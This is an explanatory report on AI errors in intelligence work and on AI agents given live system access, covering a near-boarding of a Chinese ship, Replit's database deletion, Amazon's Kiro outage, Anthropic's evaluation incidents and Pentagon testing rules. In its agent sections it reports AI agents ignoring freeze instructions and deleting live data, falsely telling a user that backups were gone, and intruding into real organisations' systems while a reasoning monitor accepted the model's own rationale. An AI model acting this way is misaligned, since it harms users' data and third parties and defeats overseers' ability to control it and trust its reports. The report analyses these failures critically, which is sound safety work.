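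Commanders treated the report as accurate. According to the passage quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were preparing to board the ship. One of them and a third source said military aircraft were in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report, learned that AI had helped produce it, and found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called off the boarding, and the ship continued its voyage.

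| Stage | Check that could have exposed the error | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot answers | The analyst compares the answer with the manifest and the intercepts | The analyst did not notice the error |
| AI formats the findings | Someone looks for the evidence behind each statement | The false claim stayed in |
| The report circulates | A reviewer asks for the sources before release | Unknown whether anyone did |
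| Commanders plan the boarding | Staff seek separate confirmation of the cargo | Preparations went ahead |
| Officials take a last look | They examine the underlying intelligence | They found the error and stopped the operation |

Officials caught the mistake at the last check by going back to the material behind the report. As far as CNN's account shows, they needed no new information, so the analyst or a reviewer could have done the same before the report went out. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits a special operations analyst with the discovery, but this seems to be a misreading. In CNN's text, the analyst wrote the report, and officials who examined it found the mistake.

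### Gaps in the account

CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, Feng (2026) notes in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. It is therefore unclear whether the mistake came from one of the best models of early 2026 or a much weaker one. The analyst's exact question and the ship's name are also unknown.

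CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying either. One source called the intelligence report "entirely false", which could mean that officials had identified the cargo as something else, or that they had found nothing in the intelligence to support the nuclear claim. Either discovery would have been a good reason to stop, but only the first would prove the claim untrue.

It is also unclear what kind of mistake the chatbot made. It may have invented an item that was not on the manifest, misread one that was, or drawn an unjustified conclusion from accurate entries. An analyst could quickly catch an invented item by searching the manifest for it. An unjustified conclusion is much harder to spot, because the facts cited to support it are real. Some pumps, valves and alloys have both civilian and nuclear uses, and it can take a specialist to judge which use a shipment is meant for.

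The same source said that the report "almost started a war". Forcibly boarding a Chinese ship would have been a serious provocation, but it is uncertain how China would have responded. In the blog post *“Entirely False” Cargo Identification*, Brittiney V (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that US special forces boarded a vessel in the Indian Ocean in late 2025, seized Chinese-made parts that officials believed were bound for Iran's missile programme, and then let the vessel go. No war followed, but China might have found it harder to overlook a raid on one of its own ships that turned up nothing. The earlier seizure could also help explain why commanders believed the chatbot report, which described a similar shipment.

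### Why the mistake read like a finding

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates how likely every possible token is to come next, given the text so far, and selects one of the more likely ones. These probabilities do not directly measure whether the finished statement is true. A sentence such as "the shipment contains centrifuge parts" reads the same whether the evidence makes it 55% or 99% likely. A user can ask the model how sure it is, but the model generates that reply in the same way, and it may be as badly calibrated as the Air Force software's 90%.

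Training can make this worse by rewarding guesses. Suppose that a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, and an admission of ignorance earns none, so guessing is always the better strategy. If each wrong answer instead cost k points, a guess would earn

p − k × (1 − p),

which is above zero only when p is greater than k/(1 + k). With a penalty of nine points, a model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure. Developers who train a model to score well on tests of the first kind are teaching it to guess, and a wrong guess about a nuclear cargo costs far more than a wrong answer in a quiz.

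Doubt also accumulates when a conclusion depends on several steps. To conclude that a ship is carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, someone might have to infer that a vague entry on the manifest refers to a certain component, that the component is meant for nuclear work, and that the buyer belongs to a weapons programme. If each inference is 80% likely given the ones before it, the conclusion is only about 51% likely (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Readers of a summary that gives only the conclusion cannot see that it rests on three uncertain inferences.

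Putting the answer into a formal report removes more of the warning signs. An analyst reading a chat window knows that a chatbot wrote the text, and may see phrases such as "could be consistent with". If the analyst asks for a standard report, the software may drop those phrases to match the usual style. Schuler writes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Readers further up the chain would have judged its reliability by that of earlier reports, which people had written.

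Intelligence officers lost track of sources long before chatbots existed. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now runs a wargaming programme at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, told the AI news site Transformer that bad officers have always failed to question where their data came from or to tell colleagues how uncertain it was (Keating, 2026, *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*). AI makes it easier for them to feel confident and harder to see where the data came from.

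Mixing sources could also have made the claim look better supported than it was. Readers told that a finding draws on both public information and intercepts may assume that each confirms the other. But if neither mentions nuclear parts and the chatbot made the connection, the chatbot is the only source for the claim. Tian Feng, formerly of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told Global Times that preventing disasters requires the old discipline of checking information against multiple sources. That works only if each source supports the claim by itself. Readers can judge whether it does only if the report links each statement to its evidence.

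Chatbots may also discourage people from looking for the evidence. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) describes research at Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, in which people using language models spent less and less time examining the results. A Princeton paper found that a popular chatbot's default replies reinforced what users already believed, making them more confident but no more accurate. An analyst who already suspected the ship would have been especially prone to this effect, though CNN's account does not establish what the analyst believed beforehand.

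### How often chatbots state falsehoods

Published error rates depend heavily on what the testers ask. NewsGuard (2025), a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested 11 chatbots on false claims that had spread online in June of that year. Of 330 responses, 30 from each chatbot, 94 (28%) contained false information, 198 (60%) corrected the claim and 38 (12%) gave no answer. NewsGuard counts both false answers and non-answers as failures, which gives a failure rate of 40%. The two are very different for an intelligence analyst, because a non-answer gives no false grounds for boarding a ship. Excluding non-answers, 32% of responses were false.

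The false claim the chatbots repeated most often was that a Chinese military cargo plane had secretly flown into Iran to support the government during the June 2025 war. Such stories could mislead a tool that mixes public information with intercepts, even if the intercepts are accurate. There is no evidence that this happened with the ship, but a false belief about Chinese shipments could plausibly enter a classified report this way.

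Developers have released much stronger models since then, so 28% is a poor estimate for the best current ones, but more recent tests still find errors. In February 2026 Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, began asking major language models about claims it was checking, just before publishing its own articles on them. It identified 39 major errors in the first five months. Some models wrongly attributed pictures and footage to Iran or Israel, and most of those asked about an AI-generated image of an aircraft window accepted it as real. Full Fact's figure is a count, not a rate, so it doesn't show whether models have improved since NewsGuard's test.

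Full Fact also found that some models gave the right answer a few days later, often citing Full Fact's articles. So the models' accuracy on breaking news depended partly on whether someone had already investigated the claim and published the result. A chatbot asked about cargo described in a secret report would have no such article to find.

Neither test resembles the analyst's task closely enough to provide an error rate for it. NewsGuard and Full Fact deliberately chose claims that were misleading people, which probably makes chatbots look worse than they are in ordinary use. Short factual quizzes usually ask for one fact and often require the model to recall it, whereas an analyst can attach the documents that contain the answer. This should reduce invented facts, since the model can copy from the page, but it creates opportunities for other mistakes, such as combining records of two different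 ships, overlooking a "not", or concluding more than the documents justify. A page reference shows the reader where to look, but the page may not support the conclusion.

A low error rate per answer on a quiz can also mean a high chance of error in a long intelligence report, which may contain dozens of statements. If each of 50 statements independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 40% (1 − 0.99^50).

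The rarity of nuclear cargoes matters more, because even an accurate detector of something rare can raise mostly false alarms. If one manifest in 10,000 lists nuclear components and the chatbot finds it, but also wrongly flags one harmless manifest in every thousand, only about one alarm in 11 is correct. Commanders see those alarms, not the thousands of harmless manifests the chatbot classified correctly.

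In a more useful test for this work, testers would give a model real manifests and intercepts whose meaning is already known, including some that only look suspicious, and count how often its conclusions go beyond the evidence. They would also have to keep dangerous cargoes rare in the test set, or adjust the results for how rare they are in practice.

### Did human review work?

The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* takes the milder view that the mistake was merely a misuse of resources because officials caught it in time. The chatbot had no power to send anyone to the ship. People made the decision and reversed it before any action on the water, as supporters of a human in the loop expect them to do.

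Keating draws the opposite lesson. People who want humans to control nuclear weapons often think of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged a computer's warning of a US missile launch to be false and did not pass it on. Keating argues that the ship incident shows the limits of relying on human judgement, because people can make disastrous decisions with AI's help even when the final decision is theirs. Keating thinks the behaviour of AI systems' users may be a bigger risk than that of the systems themselves.

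Petrov knew that the warning came from a computer and could ask whether the computer was wrong, but the officers who planned the boarding apparently thought they were reading an ordinary intelligence report. Keating calls the incident a textbook example of automation bias. That describes the analyst well but the commanders less so, since they were trusting a colleague. Teaching commanders to be sceptical of AI would not have helped much unless someone had also told them that AI had produced the claim.

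Supporters of these tools can reply that the analyst used the chatbot badly. Fortune (2024) reported that US intelligence officials saw generative AI as an assistant that would never replace human analysts. Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, thought it was mostly good for finding "the needle in the needle stack". The CIA was already using older AI to alert off-duty analysts when there was something they should look at. The alerts left out the details, which were secret, so analysts had to come in and examine the evidence themselves. If the analyst in the ship case had treated the chatbot's answer the same way, as a reason to read the manifest closely, the error would probably have done no harm.

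Schneider's *Neither Pandora's box nor a panacea*, which does not mention the ship, argues more broadly that AI could improve early warning and might make war more discriminate, partly by reducing the influence of fear, anger and fatigue. Schneider warns of overconfidence, but also that forces that never trust their AI tools will be unable to respond. Schneider proposes training users to question the tools and putting safety first when developing them. Refusing to use AI also has risks, because analysts collect far more material than they can read and would miss some real shipments.

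This reply is convincing about what the tools can do, but less convincing about how people will use them. The officials quoted in 2024 relied on the analyst to remain in charge, but in this case an analyst was in charge and passed the error on. The Pentagon is also expanding access quickly, and in its January 2026 strategy it aims to give three million staff leading AI models. Officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools under different safety standards. Schuler adds that no single standard exists for verifying what the tools produce.

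Both readings are partly right, since the early checks failed and the last one succeeded. Which matters more depends on why officials made that last check. If they always examine the underlying intelligence before boarding a foreign ship, the safeguard was real and would probably work again, but if someone happened to be suspicious, the outcome was largely luck. CNN's account does not settle which happened.

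Even a final check that missed half of all errors would have had an even chance of catching this one. CNN's sources also said that similar mistakes had happened before, and that the armed forces have no common guidelines for catching AI errors when they identify and select targets. Nobody has published how many of those mistakes officials caught. On the available evidence, the incident looks more like a failure of review that a late check made harmless than proof that review works.

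A late check is also less dependable for other kinds of operation. Preparing to board a ship takes time, and if the boarding had gone ahead, the crew could have opened the containers and discovered the mistake. A missile strike based on the same sort of report could leave less time to question it and destroy the evidence. Such an error is easiest to catch at the analyst's desk, where a rule could require analysts to label every AI-generated statement and include the passage that supports it. Later readers would then know what they were relying on, and an analyst who could find no supporting passage would have to leave the statement out.

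On 20 September US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed a different safeguard, a dialogue on AI that would include a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI-related incidents, the World Socialist Web Site reports. Shen Yi, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, told Global Times that the countries could build such mechanisms without sharing algorithms or military models. A notification system might have helped to calm a crisis after a mistaken boarding, but it could not have prevented the boarding, because the US officials who would have had to send the notice believed the report until the last moment.

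## AI agents given access to live computer systems

The chatbot in the ship case could only write text, so its mistake could do harm only after an analyst and several officers acted on it. An agent is an AI model that takes actions by itself, so its mistakes can do harm without a person acting on them. The operator gives the model a goal and a set of tools. The model writes a command, ordinary software runs it and adds the result to the text that the model reads next, and the model writes another command. This cycle can repeat thousands of times before anyone looks at the outcome.

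The damage an agent can do depends on its permissions as well as the quality of its model. An agent that can read a database but not change it cannot delete it, however poor its reasoning. Operators often grant more than read access, because an agent with few permissions can do little useful work. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) that the more independently an agent works, the more reliable it needs to be. An agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be useful if a person reviews its work, but unacceptable if nobody does.

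### The database that Replit's agent deleted

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, spent nine days building an app with Replit's AI agent. The agent writes code from instructions in ordinary language. According to the account on SaaStr, Lemkin told the agent to freeze all changes and warned it eleven times in capital letters. The agent kept changing the code. On the ninth day it ran a command that wiped the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

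When asked why it had run a destructive command, the agent replied that it had "panicked" when the database appeared to be empty, according to the screenshots quoted in heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. This is weak evidence of the cause, because the model generated the explanation like any other text, and people often use "panicked" to describe such mistakes. The sequence of events is more informative, since the agent ran the command after a query returned no data.

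Replit's apps used a single database for both development and live data, though Lemkin had assumed there were two. The agent therefore had permission to change live records throughout the project. The freeze was only an instruction in the conversation, which could make forbidden commands less likely but not block them. Blocking them required a permission setting, and SaaStr says that Replit's design gave users no way to enforce a freeze.

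The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that nobody could restore it. Lemkin tried anyway and recovered the data. Hallucination explains the agent's statement more simply than SaaStr's view that it was a lie and an attempt at concealment. According to TechTarget, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", so it had no reliable information about backups. The false statement could still have done more harm than the deletion if Lemkin had accepted it. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that, knowing what the agent was like, "I would have challenged that".

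The lasting damage seems to have been modest. The app was a demonstration, although its data was real, according to heise online, which puts the loss at around 100 hours of work. But SaaStr says Lemkin had spent 100 hours on the app before the deletion, so the loss was probably smaller once the data was recovered. Most of the details come from Lemkin's own posts, but Masad confirmed the deletion and called it "unacceptable".

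Within three days, Masad announced that Replit would give each app separate development and live databases and restrict the agent to the development one by default. Replit would also make backups easier to restore and add a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything. On 1 August, an update from Replit (2025) gave the agent access to the company's documentation and made the two kinds of database easier to tell apart on screen.

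Separating the databases is the strongest of these measures because it protects the live data even if the agent ignores every instruction. Access to documentation only makes false statements about backups less likely. SaaStr points out that the planning mode does not enforce a freeze, since the agent can still change the code once it returns to normal work.

### Amazon and the Kiro outage

Amazon had a similar dispute over whether to blame an agent or its permissions. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud-computing division, had let its coding agent Kiro change a system that customers used. According to The Decoder's summary, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, four people familiar with the matter said Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted the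 service for 13 hours in mid-December 2025.

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said that the failure affected only Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers their spending, in one of the company's 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted Amazon about it. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro asks for authorisation before each action unless the user changes that setting.

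These accounts are largely consistent. The permissions allowed Kiro to delete the environment, and the press account explains why it did. Amazon's public statement does not mention the deletion. In it, Amazon argues that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. Either could have had the same permissions, but a conventional tool deletes an environment only when someone tells it to. If the Financial Times is right, the engineers had let the agent make that decision.

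The newspaper also reported that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers who used them, and that the engineers had not needed the second person's approval that AWS would normally require. After the incident, AWS made such reviews mandatory for access to live systems. This suggests that Amazon considered one engineer working with an agent too weak a safeguard, whether it blamed the engineer or the agent.

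Amazon called AI's involvement a coincidence and said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. The coincidence argument has some merit. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that managers wanted 80% of developers to use the tool every week. With use that widespread, AI tools would be involved in many outages even if they caused none. To settle the question, Amazon would have to compare incidents per change with and without AI, and it has not published those figures. It also sells Kiro, so it has an interest in the answer.

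A second reported incident is harder to assess. Employees told the Financial Times that another of Amazon's AI tools had contributed to an outage. Amazon publicly called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", but according to The Decoder, Amazon said more narrowly that the incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". Both denials could be true if only an internal system failed.

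In March, Rogelberg (2026) reported in *‘Proceed with caution’* that Amazon had held a mandatory meeting about several outages affecting its shopping site, including one related to AI-assisted coding. According to Amazon, only one of the outages involved AI, and none involved code that AI had written. In that case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. As in Minab, a person acted on an old record passed on by software.

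### Anthropic's tests on the open internet

In Anthropic's case, the operators gave their models more access than they intended and gave them false information about it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and entered another company's systems. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems. In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, in a much longer analysis, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

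The models were doing "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which they had to find a piece of secret information on another machine in a fictional network. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, and set no limits on where they could look. But after a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises, a misconfiguration left the machines connected to the internet. Neither company noticed until July.

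Anthropic acknowledged that checking the connections beforehand or monitoring the runs as they happened would have revealed the problem sooner. Testers usually switch off a model's cybersecurity safeguards in such exercises to measure its full ability, so isolation from the internet was the main protection. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact before its July report had not detected the intrusions.

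Anthropic studied the first three incidents in depth. It replayed parts of each run many times, sometimes after editing what the model had seen.

| Model | What it wrote about its surroundings | What it did | What the replays showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The target was a real company, but part of the exercise | Continued in all four runs | Signs that nobody had authorised the attack made it much less likely to continue |
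| Claude Mythos 5 | The internet was simulated | Continued until the session timed out | Hints that the internet was real did not change its actions, but a plain statement mostly did |
| Internal research model | The internet was a replica; later, the target was real | Stopped when it recognised a real company | It stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays |

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. It said the models had "arguably reasonably" mistaken real systems for simulated ones. In September it withdrew much of that defence, concluding that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing the task and had been reckless about possible harm. It also said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they wrote.

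The evidence for biased interpretation is strongest for Mythos 5, which published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed the software. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each result from the run, without anything that came before it, and the copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the run, the model clearly identified a result as real in only 1% of its actions. It described the result as part of the simulation in 72% and did not address the question in the rest.

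Part of this gap is reasonable. The copies had to answer a direct question, and they had not seen the operators' assurance that there was no internet access. Such exercises often include realistic details, so one genuine-looking website should not have outweighed that assurance. But the assurance did not justify dismissing such evidence indefinitely. Suppose the model began 99.9% sure that the internet was simulated, and each clue was three times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. If the clues were independent, seven of them would make the real internet the more likely explanation, because 3⁷ is 2,187 and the initial odds were 999 to 1 against it. The clues were not fully independent, since one very elaborate simulation could explain them all. But Mythos 5 took about 1,900 actions and never systematically tested whether it was in one.

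The false assurance also cannot explain why the model continued when it wrote that its surroundings might be real. Anthropic replayed the run from just before the model committed to publishing the software, and added signs that the system was real. The model then wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from 11%, but it still took actions outside the exercise about 45% of the time, the same as before. When Anthropic instead added a line stating that the host was on the public internet, the model never published the software by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so.

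The model seems to have kept going because of its own earlier actions. When Anthropic inserted a reminder to stay within the exercise, the model stopped immediately in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in 40% if the reminder came three turns earlier. This may also be relevant to Lemkin's eleven warnings, although nobody has run the same experiment on Replit's agent.

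A single run can be misleading. In July Anthropic cited the internal research model's decision to stop as a tentative sign that newer models respond better, but the replays suggest that the model stopped by chance. In another experiment, Anthropic told the model that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. The model then stopped every time within four turns of losing its intended target. This part of the problem was therefore also a design fault, easy to correct, because the original instructions had not given the model that option.

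Anthropic also tested a monitor that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of recklessness. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it also accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. As with the Tornado's safeguards, one fault could defeat several checks. Newer monitors that block harmful actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour.

Anthropic was assessing its own products, and it relied heavily on other AI models to classify the results. But the assessment is more critical of Anthropic's models than the company's first report was, and Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript and given METR, an independent evaluator, access for a separate investigation. The misconfiguration also seems to have been only part of the cause. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions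 in a test where the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access.

### Are more capable models less fragile?

In a simulated version of the exercise, Anthropic's newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took severely harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models always wrote first that the environment was simulated, and this time they were right, so the test cannot show how they would behave on the real internet. Anthropic's earlier pre-release tests had not revealed the problem because none had combined conflicting signs of whether the environment was real with a task that had no permitted solution.

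Most tests of agents report only average success, which can hide large differences in reliability. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes how often an agent succeeds on one attempt, whether it succeeds at least once in several attempts, and whether it succeeds every time. If each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and the chance of succeeding every time is p^k. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time has a 99% chance of at least one success in three attempts, but only a 51% chance of three successes. The first figure matters to a programmer who can test each answer and keep the best, but the second matters more to a company whose agent issues refunds unsupervised.

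An agent's success rate on single attempts can be much higher than the share of tasks it completes every time. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites an older result for GPT-4o on simulated customer-service tasks, in which the model succeeded on 61% of single attempts but succeeded on all eight attempts for only 25% of tasks. If every task had been equally hard, that share would have been about 2% (0.61^8), so the model must have been dependable on some tasks and poor on others, which the 61% average does not show. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) recommends sorting tasks into those an agent solves every time, sometimes or never.

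In the broadest comparison, Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 general tasks, such as finding information on the web and working with files, and τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline. The agents did each task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made some of the tools fail.

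They found that reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months, although accuracy had risen much more. The improvement was moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. The details are more mixed than that summary suggests:

| Aspect of reliability | Finding for recent models |
|---|---|
| Same result on repeated attempts | Still low; smaller models often did as well or better |
| Coping with failed tools and changed formats | Good in most models |
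| Coping with reworded instructions | Modest improvement, with large differences between models |
| Confidence that matches the average success rate | Clearly better |
| Higher confidence on successes than on failures | Better on τ-bench, but not on GAIA |
| Keeping to rules, such as charging the right amount | Markedly fewer violations |

Part of the slow progress may come from how Rabanser and colleagues measured consistency. For a task on which an agent succeeds with frequency p, its score is (2p − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. A model that goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time has become more useful, but its consistency score falls from 1 to 0. The researchers chose this measure to keep reliability separate from accuracy. Operators need both figures because an agent that fails every time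 is predictable but useless.

GPT-5.5 was one of the newest models Rabanser and colleagues tested. According to Princeton's HAL project, which publishes the scores, it had an accuracy of 79.5% and a consistency of 0.84 on one of the two sets of tasks, but 62.8% and 0.61 on the other. The study used only one software set-up for each set, and another might have produced different results. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 original τ-bench airline tasks, so the study used only the other 26.

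The problem persists in later models. *DMAIC-Bench* (October 2026) gave agents three attempts at tasks that involve several stages of analysis. On one type of task, whenever GPT-6 Astra succeeded once, it succeeded all three times. On another type, 11 of the 13 agents never got all three attempts right on any task, and the best agent did so on about 11% of tasks. Running an agent again does not help much when the same failure recurs.

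More capable models are less fragile in some ways, particularly in handling faulty tools and following rules, but an operator cannot infer from a higher average score that a model is reliable. A model that can work alone for a day will also receive longer tasks and broader permissions than one that can work for a minute, so its remaining errors will have more opportunities to cause damage.

### The arithmetic of long tasks

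Small error rates add up quickly in long tasks. Suppose that a task has 100 steps, that the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, that the steps are independent, and that one uncorrected error ruins the result. The chance of success is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37, or about 37%.

To finish 99% of such tasks, the agent would have to get about 99.99% of its steps right.

The same calculation applies to prohibitions. An agent that obeys a rule in 999 of every 1,000 actions has about an 85% chance of breaking it at least once in 1,900 actions, roughly the length of the Mythos 5 run. This is another reason to enforce important rules through permissions.

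Real agents often do better than the calculation suggests, because they can notice and correct their errors. If a fraction e of steps go wrong and the agent finds and repairs a fraction c of those errors, the chance of finishing n steps without a lasting error is

(1 − e × (1 − c))^n.

If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps and a check catches 90% of those errors, one step in a thousand leaves a lasting error. The chance of completing 100 steps successfully rises from 37% without the check to about 90% with it. A check that catches half the errors raises the chance to about 61%. Programming suits agents partly because such checks are easy. An agent can run its code, read the error message and try again.

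An agent's steps are rarely independent, which can raise or lower the share of tasks it completes. If an agent got every step right in 99 tasks out of 100 and every step wrong in the other, it would average 99% per step and still complete 99% of the tasks. But an early mistake can make later ones more likely, as when Mythos 5 concluded that the internet was simulated and interpreted later results accordingly. An agent that reviews its own work may then repeat the original mistake, and so may a monitor that relies on the agent's explanation. A check is most likely to catch an error when it uses separate evidence, such as a test of the finished program or a direct measurement of whether a connection is open.

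Correcting an error also requires being able to undo it. A programmer can rewrite a faulty line of code, but a deleted database is recoverable only if a backup exists and someone knows about it. Lemkin had a backup but nearly didn't use it because the agent wrongly said it did not exist. In July, Anthropic could correct its network settings but could not undo the intrusions. Actions that may be impossible to undo have to be checked beforehand, either by limits on the agent's permissions or by a person who has time to examine the command before approving it.

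## How the US military tests AI before using it

Nobody can undo a mistaken missile strike, so armed forces have more reason than most users to find a system's faults before relying on it. The Pentagon's strictest testing rules apply to weapons that choose their own targets, but not to targeting software such as Maven or chatbots like the one that misidentified the ship's cargo. Since 2025 the Pentagon has pushed to adopt such tools faster and has cut the staff who oversee its tests.

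### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main rules for weapons are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only targets that an operator has selected. The directive requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase it does not define. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot.

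| Stage | Main requirements for an autonomous weapon |
|---|---|
| Before formal development | Three senior officials approve the design and the test plans, after a preliminary legal review |
| During development | The armed service carries out developmental and operational testing in realistic conditions |
| Before fielding | Three senior officials check the test results, operator training and controls, after a full legal review |
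| In use | The service watches for changes in the weapon or its surroundings that call for more tests |

Tests have to show that the weapon works against an enemy who adapts to it. It must complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for more input. Testers also have to look for emergent behaviour, which is unplanned behaviour that arises when a system's parts interact. If engineers change the software after the first operational tests, testers must check that its safety features still work.

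The directive sets no maximum failure rate. Testing has to meet a standard that fits the possible consequences of an unintended attack, and officials must work out minimum thresholds for risk and reliability separately. This flexibility is sensible because a drone that jams radios and a missile battery need different limits, but it means the value of the rules depends on who decides how much testing is enough.

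The rules on operators come close to requiring calibrated trust. Each service must certify that operators are trained, and must periodically review the training to ensure that operators and commanders understand the weapon's limits in realistic conditions. The controls have to show what the system is doing and how to switch its functions on and off. But certifying that people were trained is weaker evidence than testing what they understand, because trained people can still follow wrong advice, as the doctors in Pakistan did.

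### Weapons and software outside the rules

The directive does not cover cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles, mines or anything that is not a weapon system. Michael Horowitz ran the Pentagon office responsible for the 2023 revision and also led the aircraft-identification experiments. He said that other policies already covered cyber systems, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The directive does not cover decision-support software even when it recommends targets, as Maven did at Minab.

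Some weapons must be tested but are exempt from the senior review. They include semi-autonomous weapons and defensive systems that shoot down incoming threats under human supervision. Patriot and Aegis seem to belong to the second group. The exemption makes sense because such defences are urgent and commanders have long experience with them, but Patriot and Aegis have both shot down friendly aircraft.

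Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous can also depend on how people use it. Missiles that find their target with their own seeker after launch qualify if the crew's tactics make it likely that the seeker will detect only targets an operator chose. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons are therefore semi-autonomous only as a matter of policy. The same missile, fired into an area with more traffic, could lock onto a target that nobody selected.

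The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver clause does not mention the testing requirements, which are in another part of the directive. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the 2023 version for keeping such waivers and noted that, as of 2019, no weapon had been required to go through the review. The armed forces may have been proposing few fully autonomous weapons, or the exemptions may have covered nearly all of them.

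On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a national security memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive. A week later Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks of any revision that sped up fielding or compressed testing. The update was still pending on 24 July, and the deadline passed on 3 September. There has been no public sign of a new version, so the 2023 text is apparently still in force.

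### The independent test office

The armed services run most of the tests on weapons they want, which creates a conflict of interest. Congress therefore set up an independent office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), more than four decades ago. It approves plans for operational testing of major weapons and judges whether the results show that a weapon can do its real task. Under Directive 3000.09, it also decides how much retesting an autonomous weapon needs after its software changes. Retesting matters more for software that developers update every few months than for a missile that stays the same for years.

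In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its authorised civilian positions from 126 to 30 and end contractor support within seven days. The smaller office would also have 15 military staff and one senior leader. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the order projected savings of $300 million a year. According to *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*, Hegseth said an internal review had found redundant work that was not required by law and slowed the delivery of good equipment.

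Published accounts of the cut range from about half to three quarters. The higher figure is based on authorised civilian positions, and the lower one is probably based on the people actually working there, including military staff. By September 2025 the office had recovered to 45 positions.

*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examines the effects of staff cuts at the testing office. The number of programmes the testing office oversees fell from 265 in the 2024 financial year to 173 in 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for four years. Some left the list for ordinary reasons, such as completed tests or cancellation. But the workload per person seems to have risen, from about two programmes per position before the cuts to nearly four afterwards, although not everyone in the office oversees programmes.

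The cuts also removed expertise relevant to AI. One of the two directorates the office closed had handled emerging technologies, although new units for cyber and space grew. Staff told GAO that they now had to assess weapons outside their fields. They also worried that the armed services could avoid required tests by using the "middle tier", a faster purchasing route. In February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 projects on that route.

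GAO concluded that troops were more likely to receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls". It did not identify a weapon that had reached them with a fault the office would otherwise have caught, but with fewer staff the office is also less likely to find such faults. In August 2026 the Office of Senator Warren (2026) published a letter to Hegseth complaining that the Pentagon had still given Congress no analysis to justify the reorganisation.

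### The 30-day target

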